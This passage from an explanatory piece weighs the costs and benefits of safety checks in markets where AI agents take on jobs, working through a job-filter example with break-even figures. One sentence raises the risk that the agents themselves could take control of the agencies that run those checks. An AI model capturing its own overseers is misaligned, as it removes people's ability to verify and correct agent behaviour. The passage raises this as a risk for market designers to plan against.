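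Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive. Customers may then choose unsafe competitors, which is a form of adverse selection. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but this works only if customers value safety and tests measure it accurately. Powerful companies or the agents themselves could also gain control of the agencies that run the checks. Many of the proposed measures don't yet exist in a usable form.

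Whether a measure is worthwhile depends on how common and how serious the harm is. In the earlier example with 100 jobs, a good job was worth 1.5 on average and a bad one lost 2.5. The filter rejected 75% of bad jobs and 10% of good ones, which raised total value when 20% of jobs were bad. The next table shows how many jobs must be bad for the same filter to break even.

| | Filter is free to run | Filter costs 0.1 per job |
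|---|---|---|
| A bad job loses 2.5 | 7.4% | 12.3% |
| A bad job loses 25 | 0.8% | 1.3% |

In a market where only 2% of jobs are bad and the losses are small, the filter does more harm than good even if it costs nothing to run. If each bad job causes ten times the loss, the filter is worth using even at a cost of 0.1 per job. The same measures can therefore be wasteful for formatting tasks and essential for payment scripts.

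This comparison also relies on an average, which is a poor guide to irreversible harm. A market that can recover from many small losses may not survive a single disastrous one, so a designer may reasonably pay more than the average loss to prevent it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing market designs on narrow, controllable uses first, where designers could measure these costs before agents take on more dangerous work.
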